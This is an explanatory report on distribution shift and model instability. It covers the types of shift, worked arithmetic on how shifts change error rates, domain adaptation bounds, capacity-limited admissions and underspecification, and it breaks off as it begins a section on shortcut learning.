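# Distribution shift and model instability: how AI performance changes when production data differs from training data

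## Training data, production data and the meaning of instability

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a predictive model and the data it is later used on. The model may score loan applicants, read chest X-rays or filter spam. Its developers collect past examples with known correct answers, fit the model to some of them (training) and check it on the rest (testing). The model then goes into production, meaning everyday use, where the cases are new and the correct answers often arrive late or never. If the new cases differ from the collected ones, performance can fall even though the model hasn't changed.

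Write X for the input, such as a loan application, and Y for the correct answer, such as whether the borrower repaid. A distribution P(X, Y) gives how often each kind of case occurs together with its correct answer. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained and tested on and the one it meets in use, and drift is distribution shift that happens over time. The risk of a model f on a distribution P is its average loss there:

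R(f, P) = average over P of loss(Y, f(X))

The loss is a number that is larger for worse answers. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, risk is the error rate.

### What a test score estimates

A test score is an average over the test cases, so it estimates risk, or expected loss, on the distribution that produced those cases. For a model with a true error rate of 10%, a test on 1,000 cases has a standard error of about one percentage point. A larger test on last year's data would reduce that error, but it would still estimate last year's risk, not this year's. Statlect's textbook page *Domain shift* notes that the test-set estimate of expected loss may be biased under shift.

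Developers usually create a test set by shuffling one dataset and setting part of it aside. Both parts then have the same distribution, apart from chance differences. Changes that occurred during data collection appear in both parts in roughly equal proportion, and changes that occurred afterwards appear in neither, so a random split cannot reveal either kind of shift.

Splitting data by date avoids the inflated scores that a random split can produce. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of automated comment moderation, tests models on the last eight months of its data, November 2019 to June 2020. It compares a training set that ends before those months with a control set that covers the whole period, which shows how much a random split inflates scores. *Aeolus* (2025) measures the effect for flight delay prediction using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen delayed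 flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. A basic neural network scored 0.600 with a time-based split and 0.645 with a random one. Across all the models, random splitting raised AUC by an average of 0.057. The basic network's accuracy was almost the same under both splits (0.689 and 0.688), so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem. *Aeolus* attributes the inflation to future information leaking into training, so the gap does not measure distribution shift alone.

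The choice of split can also change which model looks best. *TabReD* (2024), a study of benchmarks for tabular data, compared random and time-based splits of equal size, averaging over 15 random seeds and three splits of each kind. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a smaller lead on the time-based test sets than on the random ones.

*Wild-Time* (2022), a benchmark of shift over time, shows that models perform worse on later data not only because later cases are harder. It compares models trained only on earlier data with models trained on a mixture of all periods, testing both on the same later cases. The models trained only on earlier data lost far more performance on every task. A same-period test is still useful as a baseline. *Drift Happens* (2026) holds back 30% of each time slice and measures decay on later slices against performance on the held-back data.

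*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on intensive-care patients from 2017–2019 after training it on records from 2008–2010. For every 100 patients, about 11 of whom have sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms in the later period than in the earlier one.

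A time-based split tests a model only against the changes that happened to occur between the two periods. For this reason, *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) argues that an evaluation should identify the range of environments in which a model performs well and the kinds of change that degrade its performance.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of writing the same joint distribution:

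P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(Y) × P(X given Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y given X) is the relation between an input and its correct answer. P(Y) is the frequency of each answer, and P(X given Y) is the mix of inputs that have a given answer. The main types of shift differ in which of these stays fixed.

| Type of shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | same | the relation from input to answer |
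| Label | usually changes | usually changes | P(X given Y), the inputs that go with each answer |
| Concept (pure case) | same | changes | the mix of inputs |

A lender that starts advertising in a phone app may attract younger applicants with short credit histories. If applicants with a given profile still repay as often as before, only the distribution of inputs, P(X), has changed. This is called covariate shift because statisticians call input variables covariates.

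*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example of label shift, a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become much more common but looks the same on an X-ray, so P(X given Y) has not changed. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a finding appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. When prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance that a patient with the finding has pneumonia rises from 0.8% to 30%, and the share of all patients with the finding rises from 10.1% to 13.5%. Both P(Y given X) and P(X) have therefore changed, and a model trained in August will greatly underestimate the risk for patients in January.

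Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. For a spam filter, this happens when a user who used to welcome a shop's newsletters begins to treat them as junk. The same messages arrive in the same numbers, but their correct label has changed. In medical imaging, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of patchy lung patterns that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) lists sudden economic changes and new loan policies as common causes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learning method, because training data cannot prepare a model for an arbitrary change in the relationship it was meant to learn.

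The direction of cause and effect helps in guessing which factor will stay the same. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) restrict covariate shift to problems where the inputs cause the answer, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They restrict label shift to problems where the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. They leave out cases in which the input mix and the relation both change freely, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases may not be rarer, because a pandemic can change who comes to hospital, what they have and how doctors label it, all within a month.

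Without correct answers, it can be impossible to tell the types of shift apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states this for label and covariate shift under its assumptions. Suppose the staff at the invented hospital can see only that the share of patients with the finding has risen from 10.1% to 13.5%. The X-rays are equally compatible with label shift, in which case 5% of patients now have pneumonia, and with covariate shift, in which case patients with the finding are as likely to have pneumonia as before and about 0.13% of all patients have it.

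US hospitals faced a similar ambiguity in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, and the University of Michigan switched its alerts off after nurses complained. But the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not assess accuracy, so the alerts may have become less accurate, or more patients may have needed them.

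A visible change in practice does not always shift the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that a 2015 upgrade to a heart-damage test caused no detectable shift in the hospitals it covers, but changes in the number of recorded tests of two other kinds did. Model performance also carried over from academic to community hospitals, but not from community to academic hospitals.

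### Four things called instability

Terminology in this field is inconsistent. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list half a dozen names for distribution shift itself, and quote one paper that defines covariate shift as a change in P(Y given X), which stays fixed under the usual definition. Writers also use "instability" and related terms for at least four properties, which call for different tests.

A model's performance may vary from one distribution to the next. For example, a lender's model might err on 8% of loans in one region and 19% in another, with thousands of loans in each. This report uses "volatility" to mean how much a model's performance varies across the distributions it is actually used on, beyond what sampling noise explains. The term has no standard definition in the literature on distribution shift. Schneider and Szpruch's *The New Frontier*, an article on insuring AI systems,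 uses it to mean how often a system's components change. By that definition, a model that nobody has updated for five years has no volatility, even though its performance may vary greatly across distributions.

A second property is stability, which here means the size of the smallest distribution shift that pushes a model's risk past a stated limit. Quantifying it requires a measure of distance between distributions. A model with low stability is unstable. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes a decision-tree model that relied too heavily on the number of home visits by healthcare staff. That number shifted over the years, and performance fell badly. The stability analysis revealed this weakness, which had been hard to see from average accuracy and AUC on held-out data from 2015. *The s-value* (2021) applies a related idea to statistical estimates,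 under the name "distributional instability".

Standards bodies use the word differently again. ISO (2025), the draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 on the robustness of neural networks, defines stability as the "ability of an AI system to produce invariant output under specified perturbations on input". A tester might swap neighbouring letters in a sentence and see whether the answer changes. The draft defines sensitivity separately, in terms of whether outputs stay within a certain range as inputs vary. ISO (2023), the published Part 2 of the series, also separated the two terms. The draft, dated 8 December 2025 and subject to change, treats distribution shift under robustness rather than stability. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women that ends up with 80% male speakers. Such a shift can change overall performance without any single recording changing.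 *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) also defines instability in terms of single inputs. It counts a prediction as unstable if near-identical inputs give the correct class in one environment and a clearly wrong one in another, as when one photograph of a water bottle is classified as "water bottle" and a nearly identical one as "bubble".

The last property belongs to the training procedure rather than to any single trained model. Training a neural network involves random choices, set by a number called the seed, and a new seed or a new sample of data gives a somewhat different model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in this way. On the ordinary test set, their accuracies varied about as much as they would if errors on individual images were random and independent.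 On shifted test sets they varied more, which is a sign of real differences between the runs. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) adds the term "measurement stability" for a related concern, whether equally accurate models measure the same thing.

Retraining a model on resamples of its original dataset tests the training procedure rather than the effect of distribution shift. The ISO draft gives this as one example and describes the variation in performance as an insight into how robust the model is to changes in the data distribution. But every resample comes from the same dataset, so the variation shows how much the result depends on which data happened to be sampled. Resampling also cannot add a population that is missing from the original data.

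A model's output can be stable while its error rate changes. Suppose a hospital's program answers "no pneumonia" to every X-ray. Perturbing an image never changes its output, so it is perfectly stable by the ISO definition, and changing the seed has no effect either. But its error rate equals the prevalence of pneumonia, so it rises from 0.1% in August to 5% in a January like the one above. If the hospital's limit is an error rate of 1%, nine more pneumonia patients per thousand than in August are enough to reach it. Conversely, a classifier that changes its answer when an image blurs slightly can have the same error rate in every hospital, provided that blurred images are equally common in all of them.

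## How a change in the data lowers performance

A model's risk on a population is the average of its conditional risks (its average loss within each part of the population), weighted by each part's share of cases. A shift can therefore raise risk by increasing the share of cases the model already handles badly, or by making the model do worse on cases of the same kind.

### Two models with the same test score

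Take an invented population with two groups of cases. Group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B 10%. Model S errs on 10% of the cases in each group. Model U errs on 5% of A and 55% of B. On a test set with the same mix as the training data, the two models get the same score:

Model S: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 10%

Model U: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%

Now suppose that production data is 70% A and 30% B. Model S still errs on 10% of cases. Model U errs on 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20%. This is twice its test error rate, although it is no worse than before on either group. If the inputs show which group a case belongs to, and nothing else has changed, this is covariate shift.

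Model U's error rate on any mix is 5% plus 50% times the share of group B. The 50 is the gap between its two conditional risks, so each percentage point of the population that moves from A to B lowers accuracy by half a point. Model S has no such gap, so changes in the mix don't affect its error rate. A shift can also improve performance. If group B shrinks to 5%, Model U's error rate falls to 7.5%, which is better than Model S's. Across a set of regions where B's share runs from 5% to 40%, Model U's error rate would run from 7.5% to 25%. An overall test error rate of 10% does not show this high volatility.

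Scoring each group separately would reveal the problem here. A test on 1,000 cases includes about 100 from group B, enough to tell an error rate of 55% from one of 10%. But the developers have to know which groups to compare, and a group that makes up 1% of the data would supply only ten cases. Training usually minimises average error, which is the same for both models, so it doesn't necessarily favour Model S.

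The arithmetic also assumes that the makeup of each group doesn't change. If younger members of group B replace older ones, Model U's error rate on B may change even though the relation between inputs and answers stays the same.

### Splitting a loss between mix and relation

Suppose the relation between inputs and answers in group B also changes, raising Model U's error rate there from 55% to 65%. With the 70/30 mix, its total error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 65% = 23%, which is 13 points higher than in the test. How much of that increase is due to the mix and how much to the relation depends on which change is calculated first.

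If the mix changes first, the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the change in the relation then raises it to 23%. The mix accounts for 10 points and the relation for 3. If the relation changes first, the error rate rises from 10% to 11%, because group B is still only a tenth of the data, and the change in the mix then raises it to 23%. Now the mix accounts for 12 points and the relation for 1. The 2-point difference exists only because both changed. Group B grew by 20 percentage points, and the new relation made an error 10 percentage points more likely on each added case, so the data give no basis for assigning those 2 points to one cause.

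Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the old and new relations on a third mix, which they call the shared distribution. It gives most weight to inputs that are common in both the training and the production data. Their preferred formula makes the weight of an input x proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

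where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in training and production. For mixes of 90/10 and 70/30 this gives a shared mix of 84/16. The loss then splits into three steps.

| Step | Mix of A and B | Model U's error on B | Model U's total error | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 90/10 | 55% | 10.0% | |
| Move to the shared mix | 84/16 | 55% | 13.0% | 3.0 |
| Change the relation | 84/16 | 65% | 14.6% | 1.6 |
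| Move to the production mix | 70/30 | 65% | 23.0% | 8.4 |

The relation accounts for 1.6 points of the drop and the mix for 11.4. The 1.6 falls between the 1 and 3 points from the simple calculations. This split is also a convention. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative that weights each input by the smaller of its two frequencies, under which the relation would account for 1.25 points in this example. They report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice.

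The shared distribution matters more when some inputs occur only in training or only in production. If group C first appears in production, the calculation that changes the mix first is impossible, because there is no data on how the model would have done on C under the old relation. The calculation that changes the relation first still works, but it fails if a training group has disappeared from production, because there is no data on the new relation for that group. The shared distribution avoids both problems by giving no weight to either kind of group. The last step covers inputs that were rare or absent in training, so it includes the loss on group C.

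The frequencies are hard to estimate directly in real data, which has many variables and no ready-made groups. Cai and colleagues instead train a second classifier to predict whether an input came from the training data or the production data. They then give more weight to training cases that look like production data, according to the classifier, and to production cases that look like training data. The reweighted averages of the loss give the two middle rows of the table. The method needs correct answers for some production cases, enough to evaluate a model but not necessarily enough to train one.

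Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The figures below show lost accuracy in percentage points.

| Training data and production data | Harder cases common in both | Changed relation | Cases rare or absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, then Maryland, without data on education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
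| People aged up to 25 only, then all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged up to 25, then all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In each experiment, the method attributed most of the performance loss to the kind of shift the researchers had built in. The standard errors were mostly between 0.3 and 1.3 points, so the true values of the smallest entries may be zero.

The Maryland result shows that the relation between inputs and outcome depends on which inputs the model receives. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, and education affects employment. The model had no data on education, so two people with identical recorded inputs had different chances of being employed in the two states. When the researchers added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. The apparent concept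 shift was at least partly a difference in education levels between the states.

The two columns for the mix are harder to interpret separately. Cai and colleagues treat a large loss on rare or absent cases as a reason to collect new data, and a large loss on harder cases common in both training and production data as a reason to reweight the existing data. Yet in the last experiment, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, even though the rare cases accounted for more of the loss. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between these two terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The split between mix and relation is more useful.

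Their method compares two distributions at a time, and only works for measures that average a loss over individual cases. It also averages over the whole population, so it can miss a large drop in performance in a small group. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) first looks for any subgroup in which performance has dropped by an unacceptable amount, then checks whether shifts in particular variables explain the drop.

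### When the condition becomes rarer

The same arithmetic applies to label shift if the groups are defined by the correct answer. For example, a medical test might flag 80% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clear 95% of people who don't (its specificity). Label shift changes how many people are in each group but not what those people are like, so both figures stay the same.

| For every 1,000 people | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
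|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 64% | about 25% |
| Overall error rate | 6.5% | 5.3% |

When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the share of alarms that are true falls from 64% to about 25%. A doctor who has learned to trust the alarm would now be wrong about three times out of four. Yet the overall error rate falls, because the test is rarely wrong about healthy people, who now make up more of the total.

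Whether this shift lowers performance depends on the measure. Risk with right-or-wrong scoring, which treats a false alarm and a missed case as equally bad, went down. The share of alarms that are true is an average over flagged people only, and the shift changes who is in that group. A hospital that monitors accuracy would see a small gain while its staff rightly complained about false alarms.

### How far a shift can move risk

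Total variation distance gives a limit on the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no cases in common. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the model stays fixed, then

|R(f, Q) − R(f, P)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

where P is the training distribution, Q the production distribution and TV the total variation distance between them.

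When each answer is scored as right or wrong, a model's risk is the probability that it errs. The set of all pairs of input and correct answer on which the model errs is an event. TV(P, Q) is by definition the largest difference between any event's probability under P and under Q, so the model's risk can differ between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q).

The same bound holds for other losses between 0 and 1. For any threshold t, the probability that the loss is greater than t differs between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q). The average loss equals the area under the curve of this probability as t runs from 0 to 1. Since the curves for P and Q are never more than TV(P, Q) apart and the interval has length 1, the average losses also differ by at most TV(P, Q).

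When the mix of A and B moves from 90/10 to 70/30 and nothing else changes, the total variation distance is 0.2, so by the bound the error rate can rise by at most 20 percentage points. Model U's error rate rose by 10 points and Model S's did not rise. The rise would be the full 20 points for a model that was right on every case in A and wrong on every case in B. The distance measures only the change in the data, and the actual rise within that limit depends on how the model's error rates on A and B differ.

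A small distance can still matter when the original error rate is very low. If a model errs on 0.1% of cases, a distance of 0.01 allows the error rate to rise as high as 1.1%, eleven times the original. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can also overturn a claim that a system meets a set of performance thresholds. If total variation measures the change, a tiny shift can hardly move an average score, so it can overturn a claim based on that score only if the system was already very close to its threshold.

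Total variation can also be large when a person would see almost no difference. Suppose every pixel in a set of training images has an even brightness value on a scale from 0 to 255, and a new scanner adds 1 to each value, a change too small to see. The probability that every pixel value in an image is odd was 0 in training and is 1 in production, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate.

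Many models would classify the new images correctly, because a small change in brightness changes their output only slightly. The training data doesn't guarantee this behavior, since a model could have treated odd values in any way without making more errors in training or testing. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) uses an example to show that adapting a model to new data is impossible without overlap between the two sets of inputs or some further assumption. A fault in a data pipeline, such as a switch from dollars to cents, can also give familiar cases unfamiliar values.

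### Bounding the loss without production labels

The total variation bound has little practical use as a forecast because it depends on the joint distribution of inputs and answers, and the answers are often missing in production. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) considered a version that measures the distance between the input distributions alone and adds a term for the difference in how the two populations label inputs. They rejected it because nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and because it counts every possible event, including ones like the odd pixel values, even if no model under consideration would respond to them.

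They replaced it with a bound that depends on the class of models from which the developer chooses, for example all linear classifiers with ten inputs. Their result is for questions with two possible answers. For every model h in the class, with high probability,

production error of h ≤ training error of h + ½ d + λ + sampling term

Here "training error" means h's error rate on the whole training distribution, which developers can estimate from labelled test data.

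The distance d compares only inputs, and only in ways that matter to models in the class. For any two of these models, the inputs on which they disagree have some probability in the training data and some probability in production. The distance d is twice the largest gap between these two probabilities over all pairs of models. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell training inputs from production inputs. If no suitable classifier can do better than chance, d is small. Finding the best such classifier is computationally intractable for most model classes, so developers use an approximation.

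The sampling term covers the error in estimating d from a finite number of cases. It shrinks slowly as the samples grow. For linear classifiers with ten input features, 100,000 unlabelled cases each from training and production, and 95% confidence, it is about 0.21. The bound therefore adds about 21 percentage points to the error rate before counting any shift, which makes it more useful for showing what adaptation depends on than for predicting the error rate.

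The remaining term, λ, is the lowest total of training error and production error that any single model in the class can achieve. If one model does well on both distributions, λ is small. Ben-David and colleagues use the example of a spam filter trained for one user and then given to another. The two users get different mail, but if users generally agree about what counts as spam, one filter could work for both. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both distributions, and training on the old data alone cannot be expected to produce a model that does well in production.

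λ appears in the bound because the proof compares h with h*, the model with the lowest total error on the training and production distributions. If h is wrong on a production case, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree. So h's production error is at most h*'s production error plus the rate at which they disagree in production. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the training data by at most ½ d. They can disagree on a training case only if at least one of them is wrong, so their training disagreement is at most the sum of their training errors. h's production error is therefore at most its training error plus ½ d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the two distributions.

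λ includes an error rate on production data, so nobody can measure it without correct answers from production. For example, production inputs could have the same distribution as training inputs while every correct answer has flipped. Then d is zero, but a model with no training errors is wrong on every production case. Any model's error rates in training and production add up to 1, so λ is 1. Nobody could detect the flip from unlabelled inputs, because their distribution hasn't changed. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) calls the corresponding term in its own bound intractable in practice, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even a distance of zero may not be enough for adaptation to work.

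*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace λ in the bound with a term for how badly one population's correct labelling rule would do on the other population. But calculating that term, like calculating λ, requires the labelling rule for production, which is still missing.

The difference between d and λ matters in practice because some methods try to make d small. They train a neural network to turn inputs into internal features whose distribution is the same for training and production data, in the hope that a classifier built on those features will work on both. This can fail. In an invented example, one hospital's readings for a blood marker run from 0 to 10, and patients above 5 are ill. Another hospital uses a different instrument, with readings from 20 to 30, and patients below 25 are ill. The rule "ill if between 5 and 25" is right for everyone. If a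 method subtracts 20 from the second hospital's readings, the two distributions may match perfectly, but a reading of 7 now means illness in the first hospital and health in the second. A rule that makes no errors in the first hospital is then wrong about every patient in the second. Matching the distributions has reduced d to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs an example in which matching features between training and production data while minimizing training error increases the production error. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* shows more generally that discarding information can bring two distributions closer while introducing an unobservable error.

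Cai and colleagues found signs of this trade-off in real data. They examined two models that classify land use from satellite images. The training images were from before 2013, and the production images were from 2016 onwards. One model used ordinary training and the other used DANN, a popular method for matching features. The researchers applied their decomposition to the features each model had learned.

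| Points of lost accuracy | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the mix of features | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Changed relation between features and answers | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

As intended, DANN removed most of the performance loss from changes in the mix. But the relation between its features and the correct answers was much less consistent over time, and the total loss hardly changed. On the later images, DANN was no more accurate than a model trained the ordinary way.

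### A harder task or an unsuitable model

A rise in error doesn't by itself show that a model has become unsuitable. The new cases may be harder for every model. Let R*(P) be the lowest risk that any model with the same inputs could reach on P, and call the rest of a model's risk its excess risk. Then

R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = [R*(Q) − R*(P)] + [excess risk on Q − excess risk on P]

The first bracket is the change in the task's difficulty, and the second is the change in how far the model falls short of the best possible model.

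Suppose that groups A and B are loan applicants and that Model U's error rate on group B rises from 55% to 65%. We can't tell from this increase alone whether a new model would do better. A recession might have made repayment in group B depend more on luck, such as whether an applicant's employer closes. The best possible error rate would then rise too, and training a new model on the same inputs would recover little of the lost accuracy. Or the lender might have introduced a new type of loan that applicants with irregular incomes can repay more easily. In that case, the old model is out of date and a new one could do better.

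Comparing several models on the same production data helps to show how many of a model's errors are avoidable. When the mix moves to 70/30, Model S still errs on 10% of cases and Model U on 20%, so at least 10 percentage points of Model U's error rate are avoidable. Training a new model on production data, or on older data reweighted to resemble it, gives the same kind of evidence. *Wild-Time* compared training periods in the same way.

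In the census experiments of Cai and colleagues, a new model improved accuracy every time: from 61% to 70% in Maryland, from 66% to 73% where the old model had been trained only on young people, and from 69% to 80% where its training data had included too many young people. The Maryland gain doesn't prove that the old model was poor for the inputs it had, because the new model also had education as an input, which made the task easier.

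The model trained only on people aged up to 25 lost about 17 points when tested on the general population, and the new model recovered 7 of them. Some of the remaining loss is probably because employment is harder to predict in the general population. Most people aged up to 25 are still in school, which makes their employment easy to predict, while older adults' employment depends on more varied circumstances. But a new model's score is only a lower bound on what is achievable. This one scored 73%, and the new model in the other age experiment reached 80%, also on the general population, so 73% is unlikely to be the limit.

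If a new model does no better than the old one, that is even weaker evidence, because the task may have become harder or the developers may have had too few production cases to learn from. For the same reason, high volatility in one model is hard to interpret until someone has tested another model on the same distributions.

### When one case changes the answer to another

All these calculations assume that the correct answer for one case doesn't depend on which other cases are present. Selective admissions break that assumption. A school with 100 places may accept an applicant one year and reject an identical applicant the next under the same rule, because stronger candidates applied. The change in the mix of applicants has caused concept shift, since it changed the relation between an application and its outcome.

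Dong, Garg and Dean (2026) studied how much this harms prediction in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*. They use two numbers to describe a school's admission rule. Its "instability" is the largest number of existing decisions that one extra applicant can change, which is unrelated to the stability of a model. Its "variability" is the number of different accepted applicants who could lose their place to one newcomer, depending on who the newcomer is.

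A school that accepts the applicants with the highest grades has a value of 1 for both, because any newcomer who gets in displaces the same person, the accepted applicant with the lowest grades. If a school fills half its places by English scores and half by maths scores, a newcomer still displaces only one person, but that person may be the weakest in either the English or the maths group, so the variability is 2. Rules that build teams can be much more sensitive. If a music school wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and has filled its spare places with bassists, one new cellist can cause it to reject two bassists and accept a violinist it had turned down.

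An ordinary classifier judges each applicant separately and applies a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues prove that such a model can't represent any rule for filling a limited number of places. A model that ranks all current applicants and predicts success for the top 100 can represent a rule based on a single ranking, but it can't represent any rule whose instability or variability is above 1.

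They then tested this on more than 100,000 applications a year to 199 New York City high-school programmes in 2021 and 2022. To keep the admission rules constant, they used a simulator of the city's published rules in place of the real decisions. It matched 98.8% of actual outcomes for 2022 and 91.5% for 2021, when some rules were different. They trained a separate model for each programme and rule on the 2021 applicants, chose inputs that made the rules as easy as possible to learn, and used the models to rank applicants. Then they replaced the 2021 applicants with 2022 applicants, 10% at a time, and recalculated who would get in.

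Accuracy fell as the pool changed, even on the 2021 applicants who remained, whose applications the model had seen in training. In the example of groups A and B, a change in the mix did not affect the error rate within each group, but here the newcomers changed the correct answers for applicants the model had already seen. When the researchers tried artificial rules with no limit on places, accuracy on both sets of applicants stayed roughly constant. Under an artificial rule that let one applicant change up to five other decisions, accuracy fell more steeply than under the city's own rules.

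Among the city's rules, those based on a single ranking lost almost no performance, as the theory predicts for models that rank. Rules with a variability of 2, 3 or 6 lost more, though the difference between 3 and 6 was small. With a fixed threshold instead of ranking, models for programmes that select on grades did very badly, because grade inflation had put a majority of the 2022 applicants in the top tier.

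Part of the effect doesn't require distribution shift. In a further test with synthetic data, Dong and colleagues drew the training and test applicants from the same distribution, and accuracy still dropped substantially for rules with higher instability or variability. A new pool of applicants differs from the old one by chance, and under these rules that is enough to change outcomes.

New York's Department of Education avoids the problem in the tool that shows families whether a child's chance at a school is low, medium or high. The tool applies the schools' known rules to assumed pools of applicants, without machine learning. An employer or college whose staff read essays and weigh each candidate as a whole can't do this, because nobody can write down the rule to simulate.

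## Why models with equal test scores diverge in use

Models S and U had the same test score, but only Model U did worse when the mix of cases changed. Real training also produces pairs like this, sometimes from the same data and code.

### Underspecification

A training pipeline consists of a dataset, a type of model and a method of fitting the model to the data. It is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Developers then can't use the held-out score to choose between these models, even if some of them would fail in production.

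Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, from payslips and from tax returns, and the two figures agree in every past case. A model could use either figure, or any average of the two, and make the same predictions on all the past data, so these models would score the same on any test drawn from that data. If a new tax rule then changes what counts as income on the returns, the models will start to give different answers.

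In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues at Google trained sets of models that differed only in a detail that shouldn't matter, usually the random seed. They checked that the models had nearly the same held-out score, then gave them "stress tests" on data that differed from the training data in some way that matters in use. If models with nearly equal held-out scores get very different scores on a stress test, that part of their behaviour depends on arbitrary details of training.

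The work first appeared as a 2020 preprint, so its models are now several generations old. One experiment trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, using different random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large. With 50,000 images in the ImageNet test set, independent errors on individual images could explain only about 0.2 points of that spread. The pixelated images were heavily corrupted, though, so the result doesn't predict how much accuracy would vary on photographs from an ordinary new source.

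*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) reports the same pattern in medical models. On images from a new type of camera, models that detect eye disease varied more between seeds than their ordinary scores would suggest. Models that recognise skin conditions had stable overall accuracy, but their accuracy on particular skin types depended on the seed. Laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs, so some of those labels may be wrong. In models that predict kidney injury from health records, the seed affected how much a model relied on signs of hospital operations rather than on the patient's physiology.

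Later work has confirmed the pattern but found smaller effects under milder shifts. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan estimated how much true accuracy varied between seeds across 1,000 classifiers, excluding the noise from a limited test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary images and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings. With that much variation on drawings, the best and worst of 50 training runs will differ in true accuracy by more than one point on average.

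Jordan's results also show that training many times and keeping the run with the best test score gains almost nothing, even without distribution shift. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and split its test set in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their high scores came mostly from luck with particular images.

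The same problem affects comparisons between training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) repeatedly, changing only the random seed. Scores varied about twice as much between runs as the usual error bar suggests, because that error bar covers only the choice of test questions. A team that trains once with each method can therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

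An earlier analysis estimated that 86% of medical imaging classification papers claiming to beat a rival model had more than a 5% probability of being wrong. That analysis did not account for variation between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation in a simulation, which raises the evidence a paper needs to support such a claim. The work is preliminary and takes its estimates of seed variation from other studies.

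### Shortcut learning

Models trained with different seeds can come to rely on different things. Many rely on something that stops working in production, often because of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on held-out data from the same source as the training data but fails under different conditions.

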